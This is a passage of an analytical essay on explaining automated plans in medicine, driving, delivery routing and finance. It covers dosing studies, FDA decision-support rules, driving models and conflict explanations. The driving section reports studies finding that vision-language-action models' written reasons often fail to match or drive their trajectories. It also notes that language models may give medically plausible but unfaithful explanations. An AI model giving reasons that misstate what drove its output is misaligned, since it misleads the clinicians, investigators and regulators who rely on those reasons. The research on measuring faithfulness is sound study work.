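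Doctors may have known something about their own patients that favoured the human plan, or they may have been uneasy about using a machine's plan on a real person. The choices alone don't show which plan was better, so the fall could mean better judgement or too little trust. McIntosh and colleagues did not test explanations, but their result is a reason for caution about studies that do, such as the dosing studies below. Those used simulated patients or records, and doctors may respond differently when someone's health is at stake.

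### Dosing advice with and without an explanation

Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 sepsis cases each and asked them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, doses suggested by a system called the AI Clinician, or the AI's doses with an explanation. The AI Clinician had learned a policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. The explanation was a simple feature attribution, a list of the most influential facts about the patient.

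| Information shown | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts are the differences, in either direction, from what doctors prescribed without advice. The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect, and adding the explanation barely changed that effect. Doctors averaged 79 seconds per case with the AI's doses alone and 83 with the explanation, so few of them can have studied the explanation at length.

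Doctors who rated the explanation as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who rated it as useless. A hospital choosing such a system would therefore learn little about how its explanations affect prescribing by asking doctors whether they like them. Ratings were low overall, at about 2 out of 5, and several doctors commented that the facts listed in the explanation made no physiological sense.

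This study does not show that explanations of treatment are useless, because it tested feature attribution, one of the most limited forms of explanation. The explanations gave no reason to prefer the suggested dose to a lower one, no forecast of the patient's next few hours, and no range of uncertainty. The study also had no agreed correct doses, so it could not show whether explanations helped doctors reject bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this by including deliberately poor recommendations in a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs. Explanations did not help doctors reject them.

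*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* applies the same test to sepsis, using six cases with safe or unsafe advice. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the ratings. In the study itself, each physician examined a mannequin, and a researcher playing the nurse asked for a prescription for the next hour. This is closer to real care than a case on a screen, though the physicians still knew that no patient was at risk.

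*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also used six scenarios. Physicians prescribed before and after seeing the AI's advice, and changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Their first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information. The researchers found no significant link between how far a first prescription was from the average dose and whether the physician accepted unsafe advice, so a hospital can't protect patients just by giving extra warnings to physicians who prescribe unusually.

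In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients with no AI, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose and an explanation. A dose counted as agreeing with an expert panel if it changed in the same direction as the panel's dose and was within 20% of it. Agreement improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With only eight clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

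### The US rule on advice that doctors can review

US law gives software companies a reason to explain treatment advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so it escapes the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

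1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition makes explanation part of the legal test. To meet it, companies should, on the FDA's recommendation, state the intended patients, the information the software needs, how developers built and tested it, and how its logic applies to the particular patient. The software should also report missing or unexpected data. Complexity and trade secrets don't excuse a company from providing the background, and it should put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the doctor.

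Two of the FDA's examples show how much explanation can matter. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It identifies the studies that best match the patient, provides the full reports and summarises the strength of each study, so it is exempt. The other ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so the FDA treats it as a device.

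The exemption covers few of the plans discussed here. Radiotherapy planning software remains a device however well it explains its plans, because it analyses scans and produces a specific treatment plan. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because doctors have to act on it urgently. The FDA reasons that they are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alarm, and that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, grows when action is urgent. Software that advises patients directly is a device too.

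The FDA does not intend to enforce its medical device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation. Its examples include a program that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. If the same program also analysed brain scans, the agency would regulate it.

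The guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves an important boundary unclear. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved time-critical decisions from its discussion of the third condition to the fourth without saying when a decision counts as time-critical. A sepsis alarm clearly does, but an insulin dose due this evening is harder to classify.

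The rule also assumes that doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation, but doctors may not review it. In Nagendran's study, advice influenced intensive-care doctors about as much with an explanation as without one. That result does not refute the rule, because the FDA asks for far more than a list of influential facts. But it suggests that companies should test whether doctors notice bad recommendations, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases.

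In the FDA's example of a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, one objection is that the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation. Meeting that objection requires a faithful explanation, one that identifies those variables. If a language model is asked to explain its own recommendation, it may list variables that make medical sense but aren't the ones that most influenced it.

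### What an oncologist needs before approving a plan

For clinicians, trust is the dominant motive, in the sense of deciding whether this plan is right for this patient. They have time to check, the harm may be permanent, and the law expects them to use their own judgement. An explanation of the radiotherapy plan might read:

> This plan gives the full dose to 98% of the target and a high dose to 12% of the rectum. The closest alternative gives a high dose to 7% of the rectum but the full dose to only 95% of the target. A second program confirmed the dose calculation. Nobody has checked the software's outline of the rectum. The software did not have the patient's history of bowel disease.

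The last two sentences are the most useful because they show the oncologist what could make the plan wrong, and a feature attribution would not have revealed either problem.

This explanation would not help the patient, who needs to discuss side effects and may weigh them differently from the oncologist. An explanation that makes the oncologist confident in the planner's choice can therefore hinder collaboration with the patient. If the oncologist presents 98% and 12% as the correct answer, the patient may never learn that a gentler plan was available.

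Trust also conflicts with accountability. A screen that prompts the doctor to review the basis of a plan helps a careful doctor, but it also creates a record that the doctor had ample opportunity to object. As with the dispatcher's approval, that record is misleading if the doctor had only five minutes to review a plan that takes half an hour to check.

### Who asks about a manoeuvre

Suppose an automated car slows from 50 to 20 km/h and moves out to pass a stopped van. Four people might ask about the maneuver at different times.

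| Person | When they ask | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | During the manoeuvre | Is something wrong? | "Slowing to pass a stopped van" |
| Remote operator | While the car waits for help | What is the car unsure about, and what can I tell it to do? | Live view, proposed path, reason for stopping, time left |
| Engineer | Hours or weeks later | Why did the planner choose this path, and would it do so again? | Sensor data, rejected paths, software version, a rerun with changes |
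| Crash investigator | After a crash | What did the car detect, when, and who could have prevented the crash? | A secure record with exact times |

The passenger can't approve the manoeuvre, so the explanation serves mainly to prevent alarm or confusion. In Goldman and colleagues' simulated drives, notifications reduced reported misunderstanding. A passenger may also need to act afterwards, so "Stopping because of a fault, please stay inside" is far more useful than a reason for an ordinary lane change.

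A remote operator has more time once the car has stopped. If the van is still unloading, the operator may be able to confirm that it is safe to pass, and the explanation then serves collaboration. The car should show what it cannot determine, such as whether the person beside the van is about to step out. If it showed only its proposed path, the operator might approve it because it looked reasonable, as people did with agents' plans.

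### How a driving model writes its reasons

Some driving models now write a reason for a manoeuvre before they plan the car's path. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they take in camera images, generate text and control movement. The plan is a trajectory, a list of the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one such model, from the chip company NVIDIA. The model writes a "chain of causation", a short sentence that links a driving decision to its causes, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". Its developers trained it on examples that software had labelled with human help. They say that further training aligned the written reasons with the car's movements.

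The text could influence the path in this design, but it doesn't have to. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a language model that first processes the camera images and the car's recent movements, then writes the reason. A separate component turns random noise step by step into a trajectory, using the language model's stored information about both the images and the text. It can therefore respond to the stopped truck in the images without using the sentence about it. The basic training also gives the two parts separate targets, a reference sentence for the language model and a reference trajectory for the other component, so neither target directly penalises a sentence that disagrees with the path.

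In other designs, the text can't influence the path at all. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes models that produce the text and the path side by side from the same visual information. One reason for these designs is speed, because writing out long reasoning takes too much time on the road. According to the survey, a model trained on written reasoning can keep the resulting improvement in its driving even if it loses the link between that reasoning and its actions.

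### Whether the reasons match the driving

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models in three ways.

They first kept the camera images the same and changed the model's written reason, for example by replacing a reason for nudging left with one for nudging right, or by deleting the text. They then measured how far the trajectory moved, subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking out the cameras. If the model's driving depended on its written reason, reversing the reason should have changed the path a great deal.

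They also checked whether the car's path matched its unaltered reason. The table gives the results for three of the models. The percentages in the middle columns follow from the published averages.

| Model | Effect of reversing or changing the reason | Effect of deleting it | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 scenes (49%) |
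| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | 0% | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) |

AutoVLA's reasons usually described the car's direction correctly, but its path depended more on the presence of some text than on the text's content. The reasons were therefore a poor explanation of why the car took that path. They might satisfy a passenger, but they should not satisfy an engineer who wants to know whether the car will pass the next stopped van safely.

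Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its stated reason moved the path more than in the other models, but less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Yet its stated direction predicted which side the car would end up on no better than chance. The median endpoints in scenes where it wrote "left" and scenes where it wrote "right" were only 1 centimetre apart sideways.

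Part of this mismatch may come from how Manalu and colleagues measured direction. They used the side on which the trajectory ended, so a car that nudges half a metre left on a road that bends right would count as going right. Small nudges are common in Alpamayo's reasons, whereas AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns at junctions. However, the researchers also found clear contradictions when they inspected individual scenes.

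The final test removed an object named in the model's reasons, such as the stopped truck, from the images. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text depends on the camera images. But the new path did not always match the new reason.

Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's written reasoning affects its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave the model contradictory reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or a record of the car's recent movement, and the written reasons had no measurable influence in any condition. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a driving-simulator study that found Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did shape its actions, while that of another model, ORION, did not.

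These studies used different scenes and tests. The simulator study partly measured whether the car sped up or slowed down, which may be easier to influence than its position in the lane. In a simulator, a small change can also affect what the car encounters next and so grow over time, while a test on recorded scenes measures only a single prediction. The disagreement is a good reason not to treat a driving model's explanation as evidence of why it acted until that model has been tested in similar conditions.

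Developers could try to close the gap through training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that truthfully reflects the decision. Their training method improved faithfulness by a modest 4% compared with a leading alignment method and by 18% compared with training on path errors alone, without much loss of driving performance.

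*Drive the Thoughts* examines another approach, checking during driving whether the written reason and the trajectory agree. For example, if the written reason is "stop for the pedestrian" but the planned trajectory maintains the car's speed, software could detect the contradiction before it caused a crash. This check would not detect AutoVLA's problem, where the reason and the trajectory usually agree but the reason has little influence on the trajectory.

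### Recording and reporting duties

The law on automated vehicles mostly requires records of what a vehicle did. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It requires a data recorder that logs the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For some events, the recorder must also store a reason, such as a system failure or an unavailable driver.

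An investigator can use that record to establish whether the system or the driver was in control, but not why the car moved out to pass the van. An entry such as "Emergency manoeuvre started at 14:03:07" does not show whether the car had detected a pedestrian, mistaken a shadow for one, or rejected a safer path.

In the United States, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, amended in June 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving vehicles whose automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, within five days. The reports describe the circumstances of the crash, but the order does not require companies to report why the planner chose a path or which paths it rejected.

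The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system in which a named company is responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government can require such companies to collect and share information, and it is an offence for them to give false safety information or withhold it in certain circumstances. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to help prevent more, not to assign blame. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

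These duties would be more useful for explaining a manoeuvre if companies also kept the sensor data, the objects the car detected, its predictions of how they would move, the main alternatives and the exact software version. Engineers could then rerun the scene without the pedestrian, or at a lower speed, and see what would have changed. Companies should also store any reason the model generated at the time, but label it as the model's output, not as the cause of the crash.

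### When nobody can approve the plan in advance

Accountability is the main reason for explaining plans in automated driving, because nobody can review each manoeuvre before it happens. Passengers deciding whether to use the car learn more from crash rates and test results on similar roads than from explanations given during the journey. After a crash, injured people and regulators need a record that the company can't rewrite.

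The passenger's explanation can conflict with that purpose. "Slowing for a pedestrian" may reassure passengers and raise their trust even if the car slowed because of a shadow. If the company later gives the same sentence to an investigator, it may hide a fault that will recur. The short message on the passenger's screen should be based on the detection and planned movement that the car recorded, and claim no more than they support. "Slowing: possible person ahead" is accurate whether the car slowed for a pedestrian or a shadow.

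A fuller record also has drawbacks. Cameras record bystanders, and a company may keep less data if it fears that every file will become evidence against it. The UK's no-blame inspectors could encourage companies to be open about mistakes, but someone injured by a car also wants to know who is responsible. Investigators can learn from the full record while courts decide liability separately, as long as the injured person can obtain enough of that record to contest the company's account.

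## Delivery routes and financial plans

Delivery and financial plans affect how service, money and risk are distributed, and the people they disadvantage often don't see them. A clinic that always gets the last delivery of the day, or a saver whose plan costs too much, may never learn that another plan was possible, whereas someone hit by an automated car knows that something went wrong. The members of a pension fund lose money when the fund sells shares at a bad time, but usually only the fund's traders know how they chose the timing.

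### Drivers who choose their own route

A driver can ignore a delivery plan, and so has more power over it than a clinic does. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery* reports that, over a year, three out of four deliveries by a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States did not follow the planned sequence. Li and Phillips add in their summary of the project that crews were more likely to depart from the plan, and to lengthen the route, when they had more customers to visit.

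*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used data on 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai to estimate travel times between stops, compute the fastest order for each route, and compare it with the order the courier followed. Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time overall, 65% of the time when they had two parcels left, and less than 30% of the time when they had 14 or more. At the median, the courier's route had a predicted travel time 54% longer than the computed route's. Only 6.2% of couriers' routes matched or beat the computed time.

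The couriers mostly preferred nearby stops, even when a longer drive early on would have shortened the whole route. The van's driver would also be inclined to go to A first, because the drawback only appears later, on the ring road.

These figures don't show that couriers rejected good advice, because Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul computed the routes themselves and don't know what navigation tools the couriers had. Nobody drove the computed routes, so the 54% figure comes from comparing two predictions. At the median, the routes couriers drove took 51% longer than predicted. The researchers take this as a sign that couriers had no better information about traffic, but it may also mean that the predicted times were too short. A program that picks the route with the lowest predicted time tends to pick roads whose times it has underestimated.

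### Knowledge or convenience

Some departures from a plan improve it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention couriers who avoid streets with schools in the morning, or visit offices when someone is there to take the parcel. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* explains that supermarket managers may order more than the software proposes because they expect an unusual peak in demand.

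Other departures only save the worker effort. Packers at Alibaba's warehouses follow an algorithm's instructions on which box to use and how to fill it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this increased packing time. The paper distinguishes two kinds of departure. In the first, the packer had more information than the algorithm, and so a better solution. In the second, according to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's summary, the instruction would have worked but took more effort than the packer wanted to spend.

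A company can't tell these apart by counting how often someone departs from the plan. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study of radiologists who left their assigned order of cases to do quicker ones first and group similar ones. Leaving the order lowered productivity, but the more experienced radiologists did it more often and were still more productive than the less experienced ones.

The two kinds of departure call for different conversations. Suppose the driver knows that clinic B doesn't open until minute 45. The planner doesn't have this fact and should get it from the driver. Going to B first still works, but the wait uses up all 5 spare minutes, and the van reaches A exactly at its deadline. If the driver instead wants to start with A because it is closer, the planner should explain how that would affect B. A route app could therefore first ask, "Is something in this plan wrong,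 or would you prefer a different order?"

### When a clearer model made decisions worse

Understanding a plan may not help drivers and packers judge when to depart from it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees used a model's recommendations to decide how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared an interpretable model, whose workings people could follow, with an uninterpretable one that performed about as well. When employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the uninterpretable model and made better decisions with it.

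Interviews with 14 employees suggested that people who could see how the model worked overruled it because they overestimated their own understanding and thought they had found a mistake. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Employees may also have accepted the other model because respected colleagues had helped develop and test it.

The result comes from one company, and a model that people can follow is not the same as an explanation of a particular plan. It is still a problem for the argument from collaboration, because people who are given reasons can correct them whether or not they know better. Contrastive replanning would let the planner respond to a proposed change by showing its consequences before anyone makes it.

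At Alibaba, Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead built an algorithm that anticipated what packers would do, and randomly assigned orders to it or to the original. Among the packages it targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The new algorithm changed the instructions rather than explaining them, much as a planner does when it chooses an explicable plan. That may be easier for a task like packing. But if a delivery route that drivers are happy to follow leaves a clinic without medicine, the clinic's staff will still want an explanation.

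### Which goals exclude one another

A planner often can't meet every goal, so it has to drop some. *A new approach to plan-space explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) proposes explaining the resulting plan by showing which goals exclude one another.

Their method uses plan properties, which are statements that are true or false of a given plan, such as "the van delivers to clinic A" or "the van visits A before B". One property excludes another if no plan has both. The software looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve in full, but where dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. When a user asks why the plan doesn't achieve a goal, the software finds the conflicts that contain it and gives an answer such as "Because then you would have to give up this other one."

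*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example with five packages and two trucks, each with three units of fuel. Eleven desired properties produce ten minimal conflicts. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid the road between the café and the packing station, the answer is that avoiding it would prevent two of the packages from travelling in the same truck.

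A conflict holds for every plan the model allows, not just the single alternative that contrastive replanning returns, so the user doesn't have to keep suggesting variations.

### A third clinic

Suppose the van also carries medicine for clinic C, 25 minutes beyond A on the same road. The company requires the van to make its last delivery within 100 minutes of departure, and the deadlines for A and B stay the same.

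| Clinics to serve | Best route | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, then A | B at 40, A at 85 |
| A and C | A, then C | A at 20, C at 45 |
| B and C | B, then past A to C | B at 40, C at 110: 10 minutes too late |
| All three | B, then A, then C | B at 40, A at 85, C at 110: 10 minutes too late |

The only minimal conflict is between B and C, so skipping A would not help. This isn't obvious from the list of stops, but the van has to drive past A to get to C anyway, and unloading takes no time. The manager can stop looking for an order that fits in both B and C, and choose between them instead.

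The conflict does not help with that decision. "We could not serve C because we served B" is true, but the reverse would be just as true if the manager had chosen C. Clinic C needs to know why B came first and who decided that.

The analysis also leaves out why the goals conflict. The van could serve all three clinics if the limit were 110 minutes instead of 100, or if the bridge were open, in which case it would reach A at minute 20, B at 35 and C at 75. The software treats the time limit and the closed bridge as fixed, so the analysis covers neither, although ten minutes of overtime might be the best solution. A later paper, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022), lists explaining why goals conflict as future work.

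Repetition makes clinic C's complaint stronger. Say the manager gives 2 points for serving A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Serving A and B scores 5 each day, and serving A and C scores 4, so a planner that maximises the score will drop C every time the three orders come in together. Over 20 such days, the company scores 100 points and C gets nothing. Serving C instead of B on five of those days would still score 95. Each day's plan has a sound justification, but the clinic is really asking about the month, so the explanation should cover it too:

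> We did not deliver to you today because the van could not reach both you and another clinic in time, and our operations manager had given the other order priority. We would have reached you 10 minutes after our limit for the last delivery. This has happened on 6 of the last 20 days. You can ask the manager to review the priority or the limit.

### Do people make better plans with these answers?

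Eifler and colleagues tested conflict explanations on members of the public, who chose which goals a plan should achieve. Each goal was worth points, and people earned a bonus for a high total. The three tasks were organising a family's afternoon, delivering packages by truck, and running a Mars rover. For each task, 50 people could ask why the plan left a goal out and 50 could not.

People who could ask questions did significantly better throughout the family task, and from about 15 minutes onwards in the delivery task. They had no significant advantage in the rover task. That task had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, so the answers may have been harder to use.

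The comparison somewhat favors the explanations, because the researchers removed people from the explained group if they never asked a question. Those who remained may have been more motivated than the people in the other group. The results therefore apply more to people who use such explanations than to all the users of a company that adds a "why?" button, many of whom will never press it.

The researchers also asked participants who received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% wanted to know which goals conflicted. Another 14% asked about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. They couldn't learn those rules from a list of conflicts, just as clinic C can't learn about the time limit from one.

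A newer experiment, reported in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), put a language model between the user and the planning software. The 131 participants worked on a harder version of the family task. About half chose questions from a menu and got standard answers. The others could type questions in their own words and get conversational replies from the model, but the planning software still identified the conflicts.

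People rated the conversational answers as significantly more helpful than the menu for improving their plans. But people who got them did not score significantly higher, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 compared with 20.5 for people with the menu.

The language model also misinterpreted some questions. It correctly identified both the type of question and its subject in 91 of a sample of 100. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. That accuracy matters more to a user who has no other way of seeing the conflicts.

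### Financial plans and single financial decisions

Loans are a common example in arguments about explainable AI in finance, as in the credit-scoring case before the Court of Justice. Approving a loan is a single decision, with no later steps to explain.

A retirement plan is a policy, because it specifies how much to save each year and what to do if the saver's income or the markets change. A portfolio plan may move money gradually from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, which may mean selling shares that are doing well. Selling a large holding also takes planning. A fund that sold 600,000 shares at once would push the price down, so it might sell 100,000 an hour for six hours and accept the risk that the price falls in the meantime.

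Conflicts between goals are as common here as in deliveries. Suppose a client wants €95,000 in 20 years, can save at most €300 a month, and doesn't want to risk a loss. A deposit account pays 2% a year, credited monthly. If the client pays in *P* euros at the end of each month for *n* months at a monthly rate *i*, the final sum is

P × ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1) / i.

For the deposit account, this gives about €88,400, so no plan meets all three goals. Dropping any one of them opens up a different plan:

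- **Save more:** €323 a month in the deposit account is enough.
- **Wait longer:** €300 a month reaches the target after another 15 months.
- **Accept risk:** a mixed fund that averages 3% a year after fees would grow to about €98,500.

The last option differs from the others because the fund may not average 3%. A 20% fall just before the end would leave about €78,800. The goal therefore has to include a probability, such as "at least an 80% chance of €95,000". Whether it conflicts with the other goals depends on the percentage someone chooses.

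The client mainly needs this list of options, with the possible loss in euros. An adviser needs to check the goals themselves, because "no risk" may be a firm wish or just a box the client ticked without thinking about a 20-year period. The planner can't distinguish these cases, and its reasoning will be sound in both.

A supervisor, an authority that oversees financial firms, worries instead about whether fees influence the recommendation. Suppose the firm sells two versions of the mixed fund and earns more from the one that charges an extra percentage point a year. That version averages 2% after fees, so the client ends up with about €10,000 less. An explanation that the fund "suits a long-term saver" would be true of both versions. To check, the supervisor could have the firm swap the two fees and rerun the planner for many clients. If the recommendations switch to the version that now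 has the higher fee, the firm's explanations have left out the real reason.

### Duties to give reasons for advice and refusals

EU law already requires firms to explain investment advice. Under the MiFID II directive, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and tolerance for risk, and may recommend only what is suitable. It must give an ordinary client a written statement of how the advice meets their needs. The firm remains fully responsible for assessing suitability even when software does it. The United Kingdom has kept similar rules.

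Such a statement explains why the recommended investment fits the client, which is weaker than explaining why the firm chose this plan over another. The firm could truthfully write that the mixed fund suits someone saving for 20 years without mentioning that an extra €23 a month would have made the risk unnecessary. The statement would be more useful to the client if the firm had to include the closest alternative.

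US rules on loans are narrower but require more specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the regulation itself requires specific reasons.

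These notices explain decisions already made. A lender that gives "too much existing debt" as its reason does not have to say how much the applicant should repay, or whether repaying that amount would be enough. Someone who wants to buy a house in three years needs a plan for getting the loan, and the notice provides only a starting point for that plan.

An AI agent that manages savings could fall between the two approaches. If it moves a little money every week, no single move may seem worth explaining, but a year of moves could turn a cautious portfolio into a risky one. The firm should explain the combined effect to the client, as with the hospital that postponed an appointment four times.

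### Plans that seem too large to explain

A route with 12 stops has 479,001,600 possible orders, and a real delivery network is far bigger. One objection is that nobody could explain such a plan, so companies shouldn't have to try.

Users ask about only some of those orders, though. In the study by Fouilhé and colleagues, the 19 goals could combine in 524,288 ways, but these reduced to 224 minimal conflicts. That is still too many to read, but an answer about one goal needs only the conflicts that involve it. One conflict is often enough to show what the user would have to give up.

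The objection is stronger when applied to the computation. The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a company with hundreds of clinics would have to group them, perhaps by district. A clinic that gets nothing might not show up in its district's average, but the company could find it by counting how often the planner drops each clinic, which it can do for a plan of any size.

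### Explanations that help people game the plan

If clinic C learns that urgent orders come first, it may start marking every order as urgent. Other clinics would follow, and the label would become useless. The danger is greater in financial markets. If a fund announced that it would sell 100,000 shares an hour, other traders could sell first and push the price down, and the pensioners the explanation was meant to help would lose money.

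The fund can wait until the share sale is over to explain the schedule to its members or a supervisor, because nobody can exploit it then. Clinic C can't wait, because it has to order again tomorrow. The company can tell the clinic the rule but base priority on something hard to fake, such as a prescription with a date by which the patient needs the medicine.

An explanation can lead people to make real improvements as well as to game the rule. An applicant who learns that existing debt led to a refusal, and repays it, has probably become a safer borrower, unless they only hid the debt by borrowing from a relative. A lender worried about gaming should check the facts it relies on instead of keeping them secret. Secrecy also protects a delivery company unevenly, because a clinic that orders every day can work out the rule from experience, while one that orders twice a year cannot.
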